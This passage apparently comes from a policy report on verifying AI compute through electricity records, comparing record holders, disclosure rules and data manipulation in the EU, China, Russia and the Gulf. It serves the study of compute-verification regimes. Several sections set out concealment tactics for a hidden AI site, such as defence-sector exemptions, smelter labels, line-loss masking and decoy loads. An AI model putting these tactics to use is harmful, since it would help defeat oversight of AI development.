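| Date | What the regulator did | Time since June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Found that five companies had failed to balance their accounts properly | 10 months |
| May 2020 | Approved a new imbalance price to remove the incentive | 11 months |
| September 2020 | Opened proceedings against three companies for possible manipulation | 15 months |
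| October 2021 | Fined two companies a total of €375,000 | 28 months |

Norway's state-owned Statkraft was one of the five companies that Germany's energy regulator named in April (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020), so state ownership did not protect it from another country's regulator. The regulator analysed more than 100 million trading and balancing records from the three days to find the suspected manipulation, according to its *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market* (2020). Clean Energy Wire's *Grid agency initiates fine proceedings after 2019 power grid strains* (2020) reports that the analysis identified 21 suspicious trading situations.

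The case is good evidence that overlapping records are useful. The regulator could compare what each company had sold, forecast and delivered, and the companies couldn't prevent this. But the regulator wanted to find the answer, and it had three exact dates, full access and a problem at least ten times the size of the test load. The fines also came so late that a hidden data center could have trained several models by then.

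### The data center database

The EU also collects power data directly from data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every May for the previous calendar year. The test load is well over a hundred times that threshold. Its operator would have to report the site's name, owner, municipality and total energy consumption, measured where the power enters the site, and keep a record of the measuring points for ten years.

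Most eligible data centers have not reported to the database, which would otherwise be an excellent starting point for a verifier. The Journal's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation from April 2026, cites EU figures showing that only 38% of them, about 770, had reported, which implies about 1,250 missing sites. The Commission considered 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. In Ireland, where The Journal had counted 89 data centers in 2024, only 18 reported. The Commission could therefore infer very little from the test load's absence from the database.

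Outsiders can't see the individual reports. The Commission can see all of them, and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep them confidential. The Journal found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a technology lobby group, had proposed the confidentiality clause almost word for word. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, thinks the clause breaks EU transparency rules and an international treaty on environmental information. Papaevangelou asked the Commission for records of individual sites, then narrowed the request to anonymised records after the Commission raised confidentiality.

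In September 2026, the Commission adopted a plan for public labels that grade each data center's efficiency. Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to object. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, but they won't show a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek technology press report. They will show what share of a site's power goes to computing rather than to cooling and other overheads, and that share can be the same at 1 MW and 100 MW. The Commission will consider partial auditing in a review due by the end of 2028, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft. Until then, the database depends heavily on what operators choose to report.

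The largest gap is that data centers serving only defence and civil protection don't have to report to the database. A government could put the test load in this category without falsifying anything, and might even believe it belonged there.

### Who would hold evidence of the test load

As in the United States, the answer depends on the location. The table leaves out ACER because it would have only a copy of the supplier's report. It also leaves out the neighbouring grid operators because they would measure only the country's total exchanges.

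| Location and supply | Who would know about the 100 MW | Who could refuse the host government's order to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Germany, private supplier | 50Hertz (the grid operator), supplier | Both |
| Sweden, E.ON's regional network, private supplier | E.ON, supplier | Both |
| France, private supplier | RTE, supplier | Supplier, perhaps RTE |
| France, supplied by EDF | RTE, EDF | Perhaps RTE |
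| France, beside an EDF power station and behind its grid meter | EDF | Probably nobody |

Of the EU sites, the German one would be the hardest to hide. The Belgian company Elia owns 80% of 50Hertz, so its directors would have little reason to join a secret German project. If each independent record holder has an illustrative 5% chance of exposing the site in a given year, two holders give a chance of about 10%. On the same assumption, the chance in Texas is 14%, because the market operator also handles each customer's readings and is a third holder. France has the same EU rules as Germany, but a site supplied by EDF would have at most one independent holder.

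Grid operators in neighbouring countries are also an independent check only if their governments aren't involved in the hidden project. The EU plans to support "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly the size of the test load. If several member states secretly shared such a site, the operators on both sides of a border could be working for governments that wanted to hide it.

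## China: state generators, state grids and provincial markets

In China, the state owns both the buyer and the seller in most electricity sales. There are many of these companies, and they have not been a single national monopoly since 2002. The test load would probably leave records at several organisations, but the same authorities choose the people who run most of them, which makes verification harder.

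### From one company to dozens

Until 2002, the State Power Corporation owned most of the grid and about half of the country's generating capacity. The government then split it into separate grid and generating companies. State Grid, the larger of the two new grid companies, now serves more than a billion people. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong and four other southern provinces and regions. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company, owned by the regional government.

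Five national groups took over the power stations. After mergers, these are now Huaneng, Datang, Huadian, China Energy Investment and State Power Investment. They compete with national nuclear and hydroelectric companies and with provincially owned energy groups. Many of their power stations belong to subsidiaries listed in Shanghai or Hong Kong, which the state-owned parents still control.

China took generation away from its grid companies seven years before the EU made ownership unbundling its main rule. In this respect China went further than France, where EDF still owns half of the transmission operator.

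Large factories also generate their own power. In 2016, their power plants had a combined capacity of more than 100 GW. The Weiqiao group in Shandong, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, built its own power stations and grid to supply its smelters.

Competition to supply customers came later, with a 2015 reform called Document No. 9. It let generators sell directly to large customers and to new retail companies, but kept the wires as a regulated monopoly. Provinces then set up spot markets, which price electricity for the next day or the next few hours. The Shanxi and Guangdong markets were the first to move from trials to permanent operation, at the end of 2023.

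In February 2026, the State Council's General Office issued Document No. 4, which RMI, an American energy research group, describes as the next landmark after Document No. 9. The government wants a unified national market basically in place by 2030 and complete by 2035, according to Xinhua's *China to improve cross-regional power allocation* (2026). The 2030 target is for about 70% of electricity consumption to be traded on the market, according to Zhang's *China Sets 2030 Target for Unified National Power Market* (2026). The share had already passed 60% in 2024, so the harder part will be trade between provinces. Argus Media reports that most trading still takes place within a province. Provinces have traditionally relied on their own heavily regulated coal power, according to Trivium China's *State Council issues guidelines on accelerating national power system integration* (2026).

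Each province also has its own detailed rules. Inner Mongolia's market rules (2024) run to 269 pages, with separate chapters on metering, settlement and disclosure. More trade between provinces would create more contracts and more copies of them, including copies in provinces with no connection to the test load, but it would not change who owns the grid companies that read the meters.

### One owner behind many records

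Under China's *电力市场运行基本规则* (2024), the basic rules for operating electricity markets, generators, retailers and large customers trade with one another. A trading institution in each province runs the market, and a dispatch institution balances the grid. The grid company carries the power and collects and pays out the money.

The dispatch institutions are departments of the grid companies, so the same company reads the customer's meter, runs the control room and handles the payments. In Texas, a wires company, ERCOT and a retailer divide that work.

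| Record-holder | What it would know about the test load | Who owns or directs it |
|---|---|---|
| State Grid or China Southern Power Grid | Site, connection, meter readings, payments | Central government |
| Inner Mongolia Power | The same, in the west of the region | Regional government |
| National generating groups | Their own output and sales | Central government, with private minority shareholders in subsidiaries |
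| Provincial energy groups | Their own output and sales | Provincial governments |
| Trading institution | Contracts and the basis for settlement | Mostly state-owned shareholders, including the grid company |
| Retailer | The customer's purchases and consumption | State-owned or private |
| Industrial group with its own power station | Output and use at its site | Often private |
| National Energy Administration, the regulator | Whatever companies report to it | Central government |

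The central government holds its shares in State Grid and the five generating groups through the same commission, and the Communist Party's personnel department selects their heads. Executives also move between companies that are supposed to check each other's bills. In 2018, the chairman of State Grid became chairman of Huaneng, which sells power to State Grid.

Chinese power companies nevertheless dispute payments. In May 2020, a four-day trial of Shandong's spot market left a gap of about 95 million yuan between what buyers paid and what sellers were due, and companies disagreed over who should cover it. Mixing regulated and market prices had caused the gap, and nobody suspected a hidden customer. At 400 yuan per MWh, the test load would have used less than 4 million yuan of electricity in those four days, so the gap could easily have hidden it.

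State Grid could also hide the test load in its line losses. Those losses are about 4.5% of China's electricity, or more than 400 million MWh a year, and the test load would raise them by only about 0.2%. The legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Gao, Wang and Li, 2026) describes new rules from late 2025 under which the national planning commission audits the grid companies' costs. An auditor could ask why one province's losses had grown, but the commission answers to the same State Council as the companies it audits.

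Meters at provincial borders wouldn't help much either. Where State Grid runs both sides of the border, it reads the meters at both ends of the line. On lines between State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, two companies measure the flow, but the central government controls both. China trades well under 1% of its electricity with other countries, so foreign operators can't provide the check they do in Luxembourg.

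### What the disclosure rules cover

The national rules on what market members must publish, 电力市场信息披露基本规则, date from January 2024. They sort information into three categories:

| Category | Who can see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public (公众信息) | Anyone | A customer's name and industry, market totals |
| Open (公开信息) | Market members | Demand forecasts, flows between provinces, limits on major lines |
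| Specific (特定信息) | Particular members who need it | A customer's yearly consumption, transformer capacity and private power supply |

Outsiders can't see the entries that would be most useful for finding the test load, which cover a customer's consumption, transformers and private supply. The public entry might name the company that runs the site, but a state that created the company for this purpose could choose its name and industry.

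Gansu's draft disclosure rules show how one province planned to apply the national rules. The trading institution runs the disclosure website and manages login accounts for companies, government departments and the energy regulator's local office, but a foreign verifier has no account. Whoever produces a figure must publish it and is responsible for its accuracy, so the trading institution mostly passes on what others submit. The European platform must keep information for at least five years, but the Gansu website must keep it for only two or more, so a verifier who became suspicious in the third year might find the early records gone.

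The figures may also be hard to combine. Wang and Chen (2023), of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a policy organisation, thought the draft national rules were better than the 2020 version because the draft covered more kinds of company and asked for more detail. They also urged the regulator to give the trading institutions more guidance on a common data format. Without one, a verifier would have to reconcile data from more than 30 provincial and regional platforms.

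Huanqiu's *电力市场“度量衡”初步配齐*, a state media report, says China completed a basic set of seven national electricity market rules in 2025 by adding rules on metering and settlement to a set that already included disclosure rules. The seven rules make the markets more orderly for participating companies but don't give the public any more detail about individual customers.

Enforcement remains inside the government. Under the 2024 market supervision rules (*电力市场监管办法*), the National Energy Administration oversees both settlement and disclosure. Anyone may report a violation to the agency, which must protect the informant's identity. Such reports could expose a local company that cheated its rivals, but not the central government's own data center.

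### Machines that ran for nobody

Chinese officials have manipulated electricity figures by getting businesses to use more power, without altering meter readings. In February 2020, the central government wanted factories to reopen after the first wave of Covid-19 and used power consumption to check whether they had. Caixin's *Lights Are On but No One's Working* (2020) cites a civil servant in one district of Hangzhou and several company insiders, who said that from 29 February officials told factories to leave their machines idling all day and offices to keep their computers and air conditioners on.

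Hangzhou's target for that day was 75% of the power companies used on 8 January, rising to at least 90% by 10 March. The civil servant estimated that one industrial park was really at 40%. If the park's power use had otherwise followed its real activity, nearly half the electricity needed to meet the target would have gone to equipment that produced nothing. A company in Wenzhou, in the same province, ran its air conditioners all day to reach a target of half its normal use. Companies complied because the wasted power cost little and they didn't want to annoy local officials.

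The meters were accurate, so comparing their readings with power station output would have revealed nothing. The mistake was assuming that a factory using electricity must be making something. Someone who falsely labelled the test load would be exploiting the same kind of assumption.

A host state could also run 100 MW of useless equipment as a decoy for a year before the agreement took effect, then switch it off as the test load started. A before-and-after comparison would show no change in power use. At $50 per MWh, the decoy's electricity would cost about $44 million, a small addition to the roughly $2 billion cost of the chips.

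The official totals still showed a deep slump in early 2020. Caixin's *China's Electricity Consumption Drops by Most in Five Years* (2020) reports that the province's consumption fell 21.3% in January and February combined, and suggests that the true shutdown was even larger. The Hangzhou order came on the last day of that period, so these totals can't show how much the idling distorted later figures.

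Higher officials tried to stop the practice once it became public. *Some local manufacturers in Zhejiang asked to falsify work resumption* (Ma 2020, in the state-run Global Times) describes how Wenzhou told lower-level authorities to correct their policies after a plant there ran idle machines. Caixin withheld the name of the Hangzhou district to protect its source. The story came from employees, as did the disclosures about Enron and Ketchup Caddy, but here the central government also had an interest in learning the truth.

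### When the center corrects local figures

The central government has corrected local data more systematically in its campaign against air pollution. According to a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Chinese cities used to report their own counts of "Blue Sky Days", and researchers found signs of manipulation around the cutoff for counting a day as clean. Between 2013 and 2015, the government built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations across 367 cities.

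Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automation to measure how much cities had been under-reporting pollution. Cities automated on different dates. There was no reason to expect actual pollution to jump on exactly those dates, so a sudden jump in the reported figures would suggest that the old figures were too low. The researchers applied this method, called regression discontinuity, 654 times. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

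Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. New instruments might read higher than old ones for technical reasons, but that would not easily explain this pattern. People searched online for face masks and air filters more often after automation, so the false figures had probably led them to protect themselves too little.

Automation didn't end local interference. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into the air intakes of monitoring stations, and a court later convicted them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) describes a subtler method. After a reform assigned outside companies to monitor the stations, local governments began buying services from the companies assigned to them. Reported pollution then fell, as did enforcement against polluters near the stations. Like the auditors in Gujarat, the monitors had come to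 depend on the organisations whose figures they were checking.

The campaign worked as well as it did because the central government wanted accurate figures and could punish a city that supplied false ones. No higher Chinese authority could do the same to the central government. The US embassy provided an outside check on Beijing's air when it put a pollution sensor on its roof in 2008 and published the readings every hour, over Chinese objections.

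A verifier would need a similar arrangement for electricity. An embassy sensor can sample a city's air because the air moves, but a power sensor has to be close to the line it measures, and the line to the test load could be anywhere in the country. China could permit such sensors under an agreement. Otherwise, the verifier would have only figures from the government it was checking, whose economic statistics foreign economists already dispute.

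### Bitcoin mining after the ban

China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, and the amount that survived gives some idea of how much computing can be hidden in its power system. Mining machines compete to guess a number, and the network's total rate of guessing, called its hashrate, is public. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses a second. The hashrate doesn't show where the machines are, so outsiders have to estimate each country's share.

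The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners who connected to mining pools, which combine many miners' machines and share the rewards. In its *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's share falls to zero in July and August 2021, then jumps to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The centre thinks many miners had kept running behind foreign proxy servers to hide their location, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. The centre also estimated that 3% of the world's mining was in Germany, where it knew of no significant mines.

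The pools that supplied the data covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, according to the centre's *Methodology*. For one pool, so many miners appeared to be in Zhejiang that the centre reassigned them to other provinces in proportion to the rest of that pool's data.

Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a service of the mining company Luxor, which combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and use of mining software (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Machine sales can reveal miners who disguise their internet addresses, but the estimates depend on how much weight Luxor gives each source.

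| Period | China's estimated share | Hashrate in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 EH/s | Cambridge centre |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge centre |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s | Cambridge centre |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Spring 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Summer 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

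China's bitcoin hashrate more than tripled between 2022 and 2025 as newer machines did more with the same power, but its share of the global total fell because the rest of the world's hashrate grew faster. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, though low bitcoin prices were also driving miners out of business in most countries.

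*China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) equates 100 EH/s with about 1.3 GW. At that rate, China's Bitcoin mines were using about 1.5 GW in summer 2026, or 15 test loads. The conversion assumes very efficient machines. If the miners had older ones that used twice as much power for the same hash rate, the total would be nearly 3 GW.

Harper's report also shows how unreliable the estimates are. In December 2025, industry sources claimed that inspections in Xinjiang had shut down 100 EH/s and at least 400,000 machines. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared the figures for individual pools and found that the largest losses came from pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut power use. Most pools with Chinese origins recovered within days. Only one had a lasting loss, of about 20 EH/s, which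 is a fifth of the claimed shutdown and would be 260 MW. Some miners may have switched off during inspections and then restarted, but these data would not distinguish that from a brief fault.

Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* still repeated the larger claim of 1.3 GW and 400,000 machines, and dated the raid to January 2026. Outsiders with daily public data therefore disagreed about the month and about whether thirteen test loads had disappeared or only two or three.

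### Did the grid companies notice?

Nobody outside China seems to know where most of its Bitcoin mines are. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that public data aren't broken down by province. Its evidence for Xinjiang came from people who sold or shipped mining machines, and it couldn't confirm rumours of police raids there.

The Cambridge centre suggests that miners escaped detection by using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. A grid company could miss a mine that ran on power from an isolated hydroelectric dam, or one that used a few hundred kilowatts inside a factory. But grid companies are unlikely to have missed large mines on their own networks for five years, because mines run day and night and State Grid's database of customers and meter readings is among the largest in the world.

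Official tolerance better explains the large sites. TheEnergyMag concludes that authorities left mines in remote parts of Xinjiang alone as long as their operators kept quiet, and that boasting about them on Chinese social media may have provoked the inspections. Local governments there often have more wind and solar power than they can use or export, so a mine can bring in money from electricity that would otherwise be wasted. This explanation relies on a trade newsletter's inference rather than grid records, but it fits the pattern of local officials ignoring central policies that cost them money.

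The Bitcoin mines show that local authorities and power suppliers can know about illegal computing for years without outsiders learning its location, but not that a local official could hide the test load from State Grid. People outside China know the mines exist because miners have to submit their results to a worldwide network to earn money. A secret AI site would be even harder to detect because it has no public hashrate.

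### What companies could reveal, and at what risk

The listed power companies publish a lot of data, but mostly about production. Huaneng Power International, a Huaneng subsidiary listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, reports its output by province every quarter. It generates about 450 million MWh a year, so even if it supplied the whole test load, its output would rise by only 0.2%. State Grid has no public shareholders.

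Investors have exposed more about electricity at a private company. In 2017, Emerson Analytics, a short seller, accused Weiqiao's listed subsidiary, China Hongqiao, of understating its costs, including those of the power it generated. Hongqiao denied this. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, wanted an independent investigation, and the shares stopped trading in Hong Kong for about seven months. Outsiders could challenge the figures because they could estimate the company's electricity use fairly well from its aluminium production. They couldn't check an AI data center's electricity bill this way because it has no public output to compare.

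The Chinese partnerships of international accounting firms audit many Chinese companies. They have to keep their working papers in mainland China and need government approval to send them abroad. An auditor might notice payments from a large unexplained customer, but the test load's bill would be a tiny part of a grid company's revenue.

Fuel records are weak evidence too. A coal plant supplying the test load would burn roughly a third of a million tonnes a year, while China produces more than 4.7 billion tonnes. China Energy Investment owns coal mines, railways, ports and power stations, so a single state company could mine, move and burn the coal.

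Foreign-owned factories buy power in China's provincial markets. As market members, they can see information classed as "open" for their province, such as flows between provinces and limits on major lines. A verifier could learn more about the grid from one of their accounts than from the public website. But passing the data to a foreign government would put the company's staff in serious danger.

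Xue Feng, an American geologist, arranged the purchase of a database of Chinese oil wells for a US consultancy. The authorities classified the data after the sale, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. In 2023, China widened its definition of espionage to cover any documents or data that concern national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without permission.

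An agreement could require China to exempt disclosures to the verifier from these laws, but an informant would still have to trust the government to respect the exemption. So the chance that a given record-holder discloses in a year would probably be below the illustrative 5%.

### Whose evidence would be independent

The answer in China depends mainly on which level of government owns the test load:

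| Location and supply | Who would know about the 100 MW | Who could refuse a provincial order to lie | Who could refuse a central order to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid's network, private retailer | State Grid, trading institution, retailer | State Grid | Nobody reliably |
| Western Inner Mongolia, regional grid | Inner Mongolia Power, trading institution, retailer | Nobody reliably | Nobody reliably |
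| Private aluminium complex with its own power stations | The industrial group, perhaps its coal supplier | Coal supplier, if the central government owns it | Nobody reliably |
| Beside a national group's power station and behind its grid meter | The generating group | The generating group | Nobody reliably |

A provincial government would take a considerable risk by hiding the site on State Grid's network, because State Grid's managers owe their jobs to the central government and could report the load to it. Even in western Inner Mongolia, central inspectors could demand the regional company's records, but they would first need a reason to look.

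If the central government owned the site, the chain of command that controls State Grid would also be keeping the site secret. State Grid, the trading institution and a private retailer might each have an accurate record of the site's 100 MW demand. The retailer can dispute a settlement error, but it can't expect a court to protect it from a security order, and Chinese intelligence law obliges organisations to cooperate with the security services. A verifier would therefore count the three as roughly one independent record holder, compared with three in Texas.

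A smelter label would be especially plausible in China. Aluminium smelters there use more than 60 GW, enough for over 600 test loads, and many have their own power stations. Nearly everyone who could contradict the label without the Chinese government's permission would be outside the country. A foreign chipmaker would know what it had sold, but that wouldn't help if the site used Chinese chips. Satellites could photograph the cooling equipment. Former employees abroad might talk, though the government could threaten their relatives in China.

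## Russia and the Gulf states: private owners under state direction

A host state can't easily give orders to a foreign shareholder in one of its power companies, but it may be able to force the shareholder out. Russia sold large power stations to foreign companies in the 2000s and forced out the last of those companies in April 2023. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still recruit foreign companies to own part of their new stations. In all three countries, state-controlled companies own most of the wires and would normally read the test load's meter.

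### A market that the state bought back

When reform began, RAO UES owned 72% of Russia's generating capacity and 95% of its transmission grid, according to APEC's *Electricity in Russia*. It also controlled dispatch and 72 regional utilities. Palamarchuk's *Status of Electric Power Sector Reform in Russia* (2016) lists ageing equipment, large distribution losses and very low retail tariffs among the reasons for breaking up the company.

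RAO UES ceased to exist in July 2008. The state kept the main grid, the system operator, the nuclear plants and most hydropower, and private investors could buy many of the other power stations. The reformers hoped for 4.3 trillion roubles ($182 billion) of investment between 2008 and 2012, according to Seed Daily. Enel of Italy, Fortum of Finland and E.ON of Germany, whose Russian business later passed to Uniper, bought generating companies.

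The wholesale market that replaced RAO UES works much like the one in Texas. Generators offer power for each hour of the next day, and the system operator supplies a model of the network. A separate company, the trading system administrator (ATS), calculates prices at thousands of nodes and what each participant owes. It also decides who may trade, according to projectfinance.law's *Electric power sector reform in Russia*. If the test load bought its power through a retailer, the retailer, the grid company, the system operator and ATS could all have records of it.

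State-linked groups soon bought much of what the state had sold. Gazprom, the state gas company, took control of the main generators in Moscow and St Petersburg. Inter RAO, a state-controlled electricity trader, acquired two other large generating companies. Together with the nuclear and hydroelectric companies, these groups own more than half of Russia's capacity. Rosseti, the state-controlled grid company, owns the main transmission lines and most regional networks, and the government has seats on the board of the association that owns ATS. The government could therefore instruct three of the four record-holders directly, and a private retailer would be taking a risk by refusing an instruction.

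### How the foreign owners left

Enel sold its Russian business to the oil company Lukoil in autumn 2022, which left Fortum and Uniper as the only foreign investors in the power sector, according to OSW (2023), a Polish research institute. Uniper had found a Russian buyer that September, but the government had not approved the sale. Interfax's *Uniper says has no de-facto operational control over Unipro* reports that Uniper had been unable to run its subsidiary, Unipro, since the end of 2022.

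On 25 April 2023, President Putin put the foreign shareholdings in both companies under the temporary management of the state property agency. His order, *Presidential Decree No. 302 on Interim Administration* (2023), took effect on the day it was published. New directors, both former managers at the state oil company Rosneft, arrived the next day. The Finnish government's majority stake in Fortum didn't protect the company.

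Fortum has since demanded several billion euros in compensation. Moscow denies expropriating anything, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Global Trade Alert's *Russia* (2023) gives no end date for the temporary management of Unipro and lists similar seizures of other companies as recent as August 2026.

The seizure deprived a verifier of only limited evidence. Unipro had 11.3 GW of capacity, according to Enerdata's *Russia takes control of Uniper and Fortum power plants*. Fortum had about 4.7 GW of thermal plants and Enel about 5.6 GW, so the three foreign owners together had good records for less than a tenth of Russia's capacity. They knew how much fuel their stations burned and how much power they sold, but they sold most of it into a common market and didn't know who used it. They could have contradicted a false output figure for one of their own stations, but the government could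 have falsified the figure for a Gazprom station instead.

Uniper's experience also shows that ownership is a poor guide to who controls the records. Uniper lost control of Unipro months before the decree but still owned 83.73% of the company in early 2023. A verifier working from a list of shareholders would have wrongly counted Uniper as an independent record-holder.

### What Russia stopped publishing

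The government restricted fuel data before it seized the power stations. In April 2022, a branch of the Energy Ministry stopped publishing oil production by company. On 24 June, it stopped publishing other reports, including coal deliveries and industrial gas consumption by region, according to Interfax's *CDU TEK stops disclosing data on gas, coal, oil refining, drilling* (2022). The branch said that foreign governments discussing sanctions could use the figures to put pressure on Russian companies.

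A verifier might have used the regional gas figures to check whether a region's power stations were burning more fuel than their reported output required. The test load would have been hard to detect this way because it uses very little gas compared with a large industrial region, but the figures would have made a larger program harder to conceal.

Russia also let state companies under sanctions hide their purchases. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sealing sanctioned Russian state companies procurement data skewed statistics* (2022) reports that even the Finance Ministry could no longer see all the procurement data. Such a company could buy transformers for the test load without publishing a tender. Companies with traded shares or bonds may withhold information too, and in December 2024 Russia's central bank and Finance Ministry sent them guidance on using this right.

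Much of the planning data stayed public. In November 2023, Russia's Energy Ministry approved a six-year development program for the power system, *Схема и программа развития электроэнергетических систем России на 2024* (2023). It covers forecast demand and the power stations needed to meet it. TASS, the state news agency, reported planned electricity exports for each year to 2028. The system operator was still publishing solar and wind data by region in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. These figures describe whole regions or power stations, so a verifier could use them to study the grid but not to find an individual customer.

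Foreign meters at Russia's borders now record less of its electricity than they used to. Exports to the EU stopped in May 2022, and the Baltic states disconnected from the Russian grid in February 2025. China and Kazakhstan still measure what they receive. Planned exports for 2023 were 12.88 billion kWh, about 1% of Russia's generation, so border readings would do little to limit false reporting of the rest.

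Ukraine has closed electricity data just as quickly, to protect its grid from Russian attack. The energy minister signed an order on 27 December 2024, and by 30 December the state market operator had stopped publishing trading data, according to Bukvy's *Ukraine restricts public access to electricity market trading data*. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy research organisation, notes that hourly prices remained available but the operator removed its historical trading data. A verifier that relies on a public website should download the records while they are still available.

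### How Russian grid companies find hidden miners

Russian grid companies find loads much smaller than 100 MW when they have a reason to look. Russia legalised cryptocurrency mining in November 2024, with a register for businesses, then banned it in several regions that were short of power. The bans cover much of the North Caucasus and, since April 2025, the south of Siberia's Irkutsk region, where household electricity is very cheap. Some miners pose as households to get that price, and others connect to a line without a meter.

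Grid companies detect the two groups in different ways. A miner posing as a household has an accurate meter, so a house that draws 30 kW day and night is easy to pick out from billing data. A miner without a meter raises the balance residual at the local transformer, which serves so few customers that a single miner stands out, and engineers then inspect the line. In July 2025, inspectors in Buryatia, east of Lake Baikal, found a truck containing 95 mining machines and a transformer, connected to a 10,000-volt line. Such machines use about 3.3 kW each, so the truck probably drew around 300 kW.

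Rosseti reported about 130 cases of illegal mining in 2024 and put its losses at more than 1.3 billion roubles. At an assumed price of 4.5 roubles per kWh, the losses equal about 290 million kWh, or an average draw of 33 MW across all the cases. That is about 250 kW per case, one four-hundredth of the test load. Rosseti may have included penalties in its losses, in which case the miners used less electricity.

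These numbers can't show what share of illegal miners Rosseti catches, because nobody knows how many it has missed. In mid-2025, a deputy finance minister estimated that only about 30% of miners had joined the register. Grid companies may have known many of the others as ordinary customers. Rosseti also had a good reason to look for miners who were stealing its electricity.

A private company would therefore struggle to keep an unmetered 100 MW site secret from Rosseti. It would do better to pay for the power and misreport what the site is for. If the Russian government owned the site, Rosseti's ability to find such loads would not help a foreign verifier.

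### One buyer for every power station

The state-owned Saudi Power Procurement Company (SPPC) buys power from generators under long contracts. The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), also state-owned, does the same in Abu Dhabi. Foreign companies bid to build a power station, own part of it and sell its whole output to the state buyer, often for 25 years.

Abu Dhabi's newest contract of this kind is for Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas-fired station due to open in 2029. TAQA, a state-controlled company that also owns Abu Dhabi's electricity networks, holds 60% of it. Sembcorp of Singapore and Aljomaih of Saudi Arabia hold the other 40%, but they own 60% of the company that will operate the station, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026). The lenders include British, Singaporean, German and Chinese banks. Khaleej Times' *Taqa-led consortium awarded Taweelah C power project contract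 by UAE’s EWEC* (2026) reports that EWEC will be the only customer until 2050 and that Siemens Energy will supply the turbines.

Saudi Arabia uses similar contracts. TAQA and JERA, a Japanese power company, own most of two stations being built at Rumah and Al Nairyah, with a combined capacity of 3.6 GW. TAQA, which Abu Dhabi controls, will therefore know how much power the two Saudi stations produce.

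These contracts are private, but power stations financed this way normally give outsiders the following information:

| Outsider | Example | What it normally sees | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-owner that helps run the station | Sembcorp at Taweelah C | Output, fuel use and repairs | Continuously |
| Lender | HSBC, DBS and ICBC at Taweelah C | Total output, income and forecasts | Monthly or quarterly |
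| Bondholder | Investors in Abu Dhabi's Sweihan solar plant | Audited accounts and a summary of operations | Once or twice a year |
| Turbine maker | Siemens Energy at Taweelah C | Operating hours, temperatures and output | Continuously, if it has a service contract |

The co-owners' records are especially good for gas-fired power stations, because the state buyer usually supplies the fuel. The contract sets how much gas the station should need for each MWh, and the owners pay if it burns more, so both sides have a reason to measure gas and electricity accurately.

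But they have little reason to ask why output has changed. Most of the owners' income is a fixed payment for keeping the station available, whether or not EWEC needs its power. If one station the size of Taweelah C supplied the whole test load, its output would rise by 100 MW, about 4% of its capacity. A hot week could easily cause the same rise. The bank would still get its money, and no one at the station would know where the extra power went.

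A verifier with access to all the foreign co-owners could add up the output of their plants to get a reliable minimum for the country's generation. In the UAE, even the Barakah nuclear plant has a foreign co-owner, Korea's KEPCO, which holds 18%. To report 100 MW too little, the state would have to choose a station without a foreign partner or persuade the partner to cooperate.

Hiding the test load among customers would be easier. The UAE used about 173 TWh in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The test load would add 0.5%, which TAQA's network companies and EWEC could attribute to air conditioning or line losses. No foreign co-owner has the customer records needed to contradict them.

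Fuel suppliers would know even less. Abu Dhabi buys some of its gas from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline, and France's TotalEnergies and America's Occidental own shares in the pipeline company. The test load would need about 19 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 1% of what the pipeline carries. The state could also supply that amount from its own fields.

### The shared grid between Gulf states

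A high-voltage line links Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar, the UAE and Oman. The six states jointly own the authority that runs the line and meters what each country takes, so no single government can simply order it to change its figures. The line stayed in service from 2017 to 2021, even though Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had cut most other ties with Qatar. Saudi Arabia's readings should be especially clear, because its grid runs at 60 cycles per second and its neighbours' grids run at 50, so power passing between them has to go through a converter station.

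The countries built the line mainly to help one another in emergencies and trade well under 1% of their electricity over it, so its meters reveal little. As in Europe, the meters would not register a test load supplied by domestic power stations.

### How much of Stargate UAE exists

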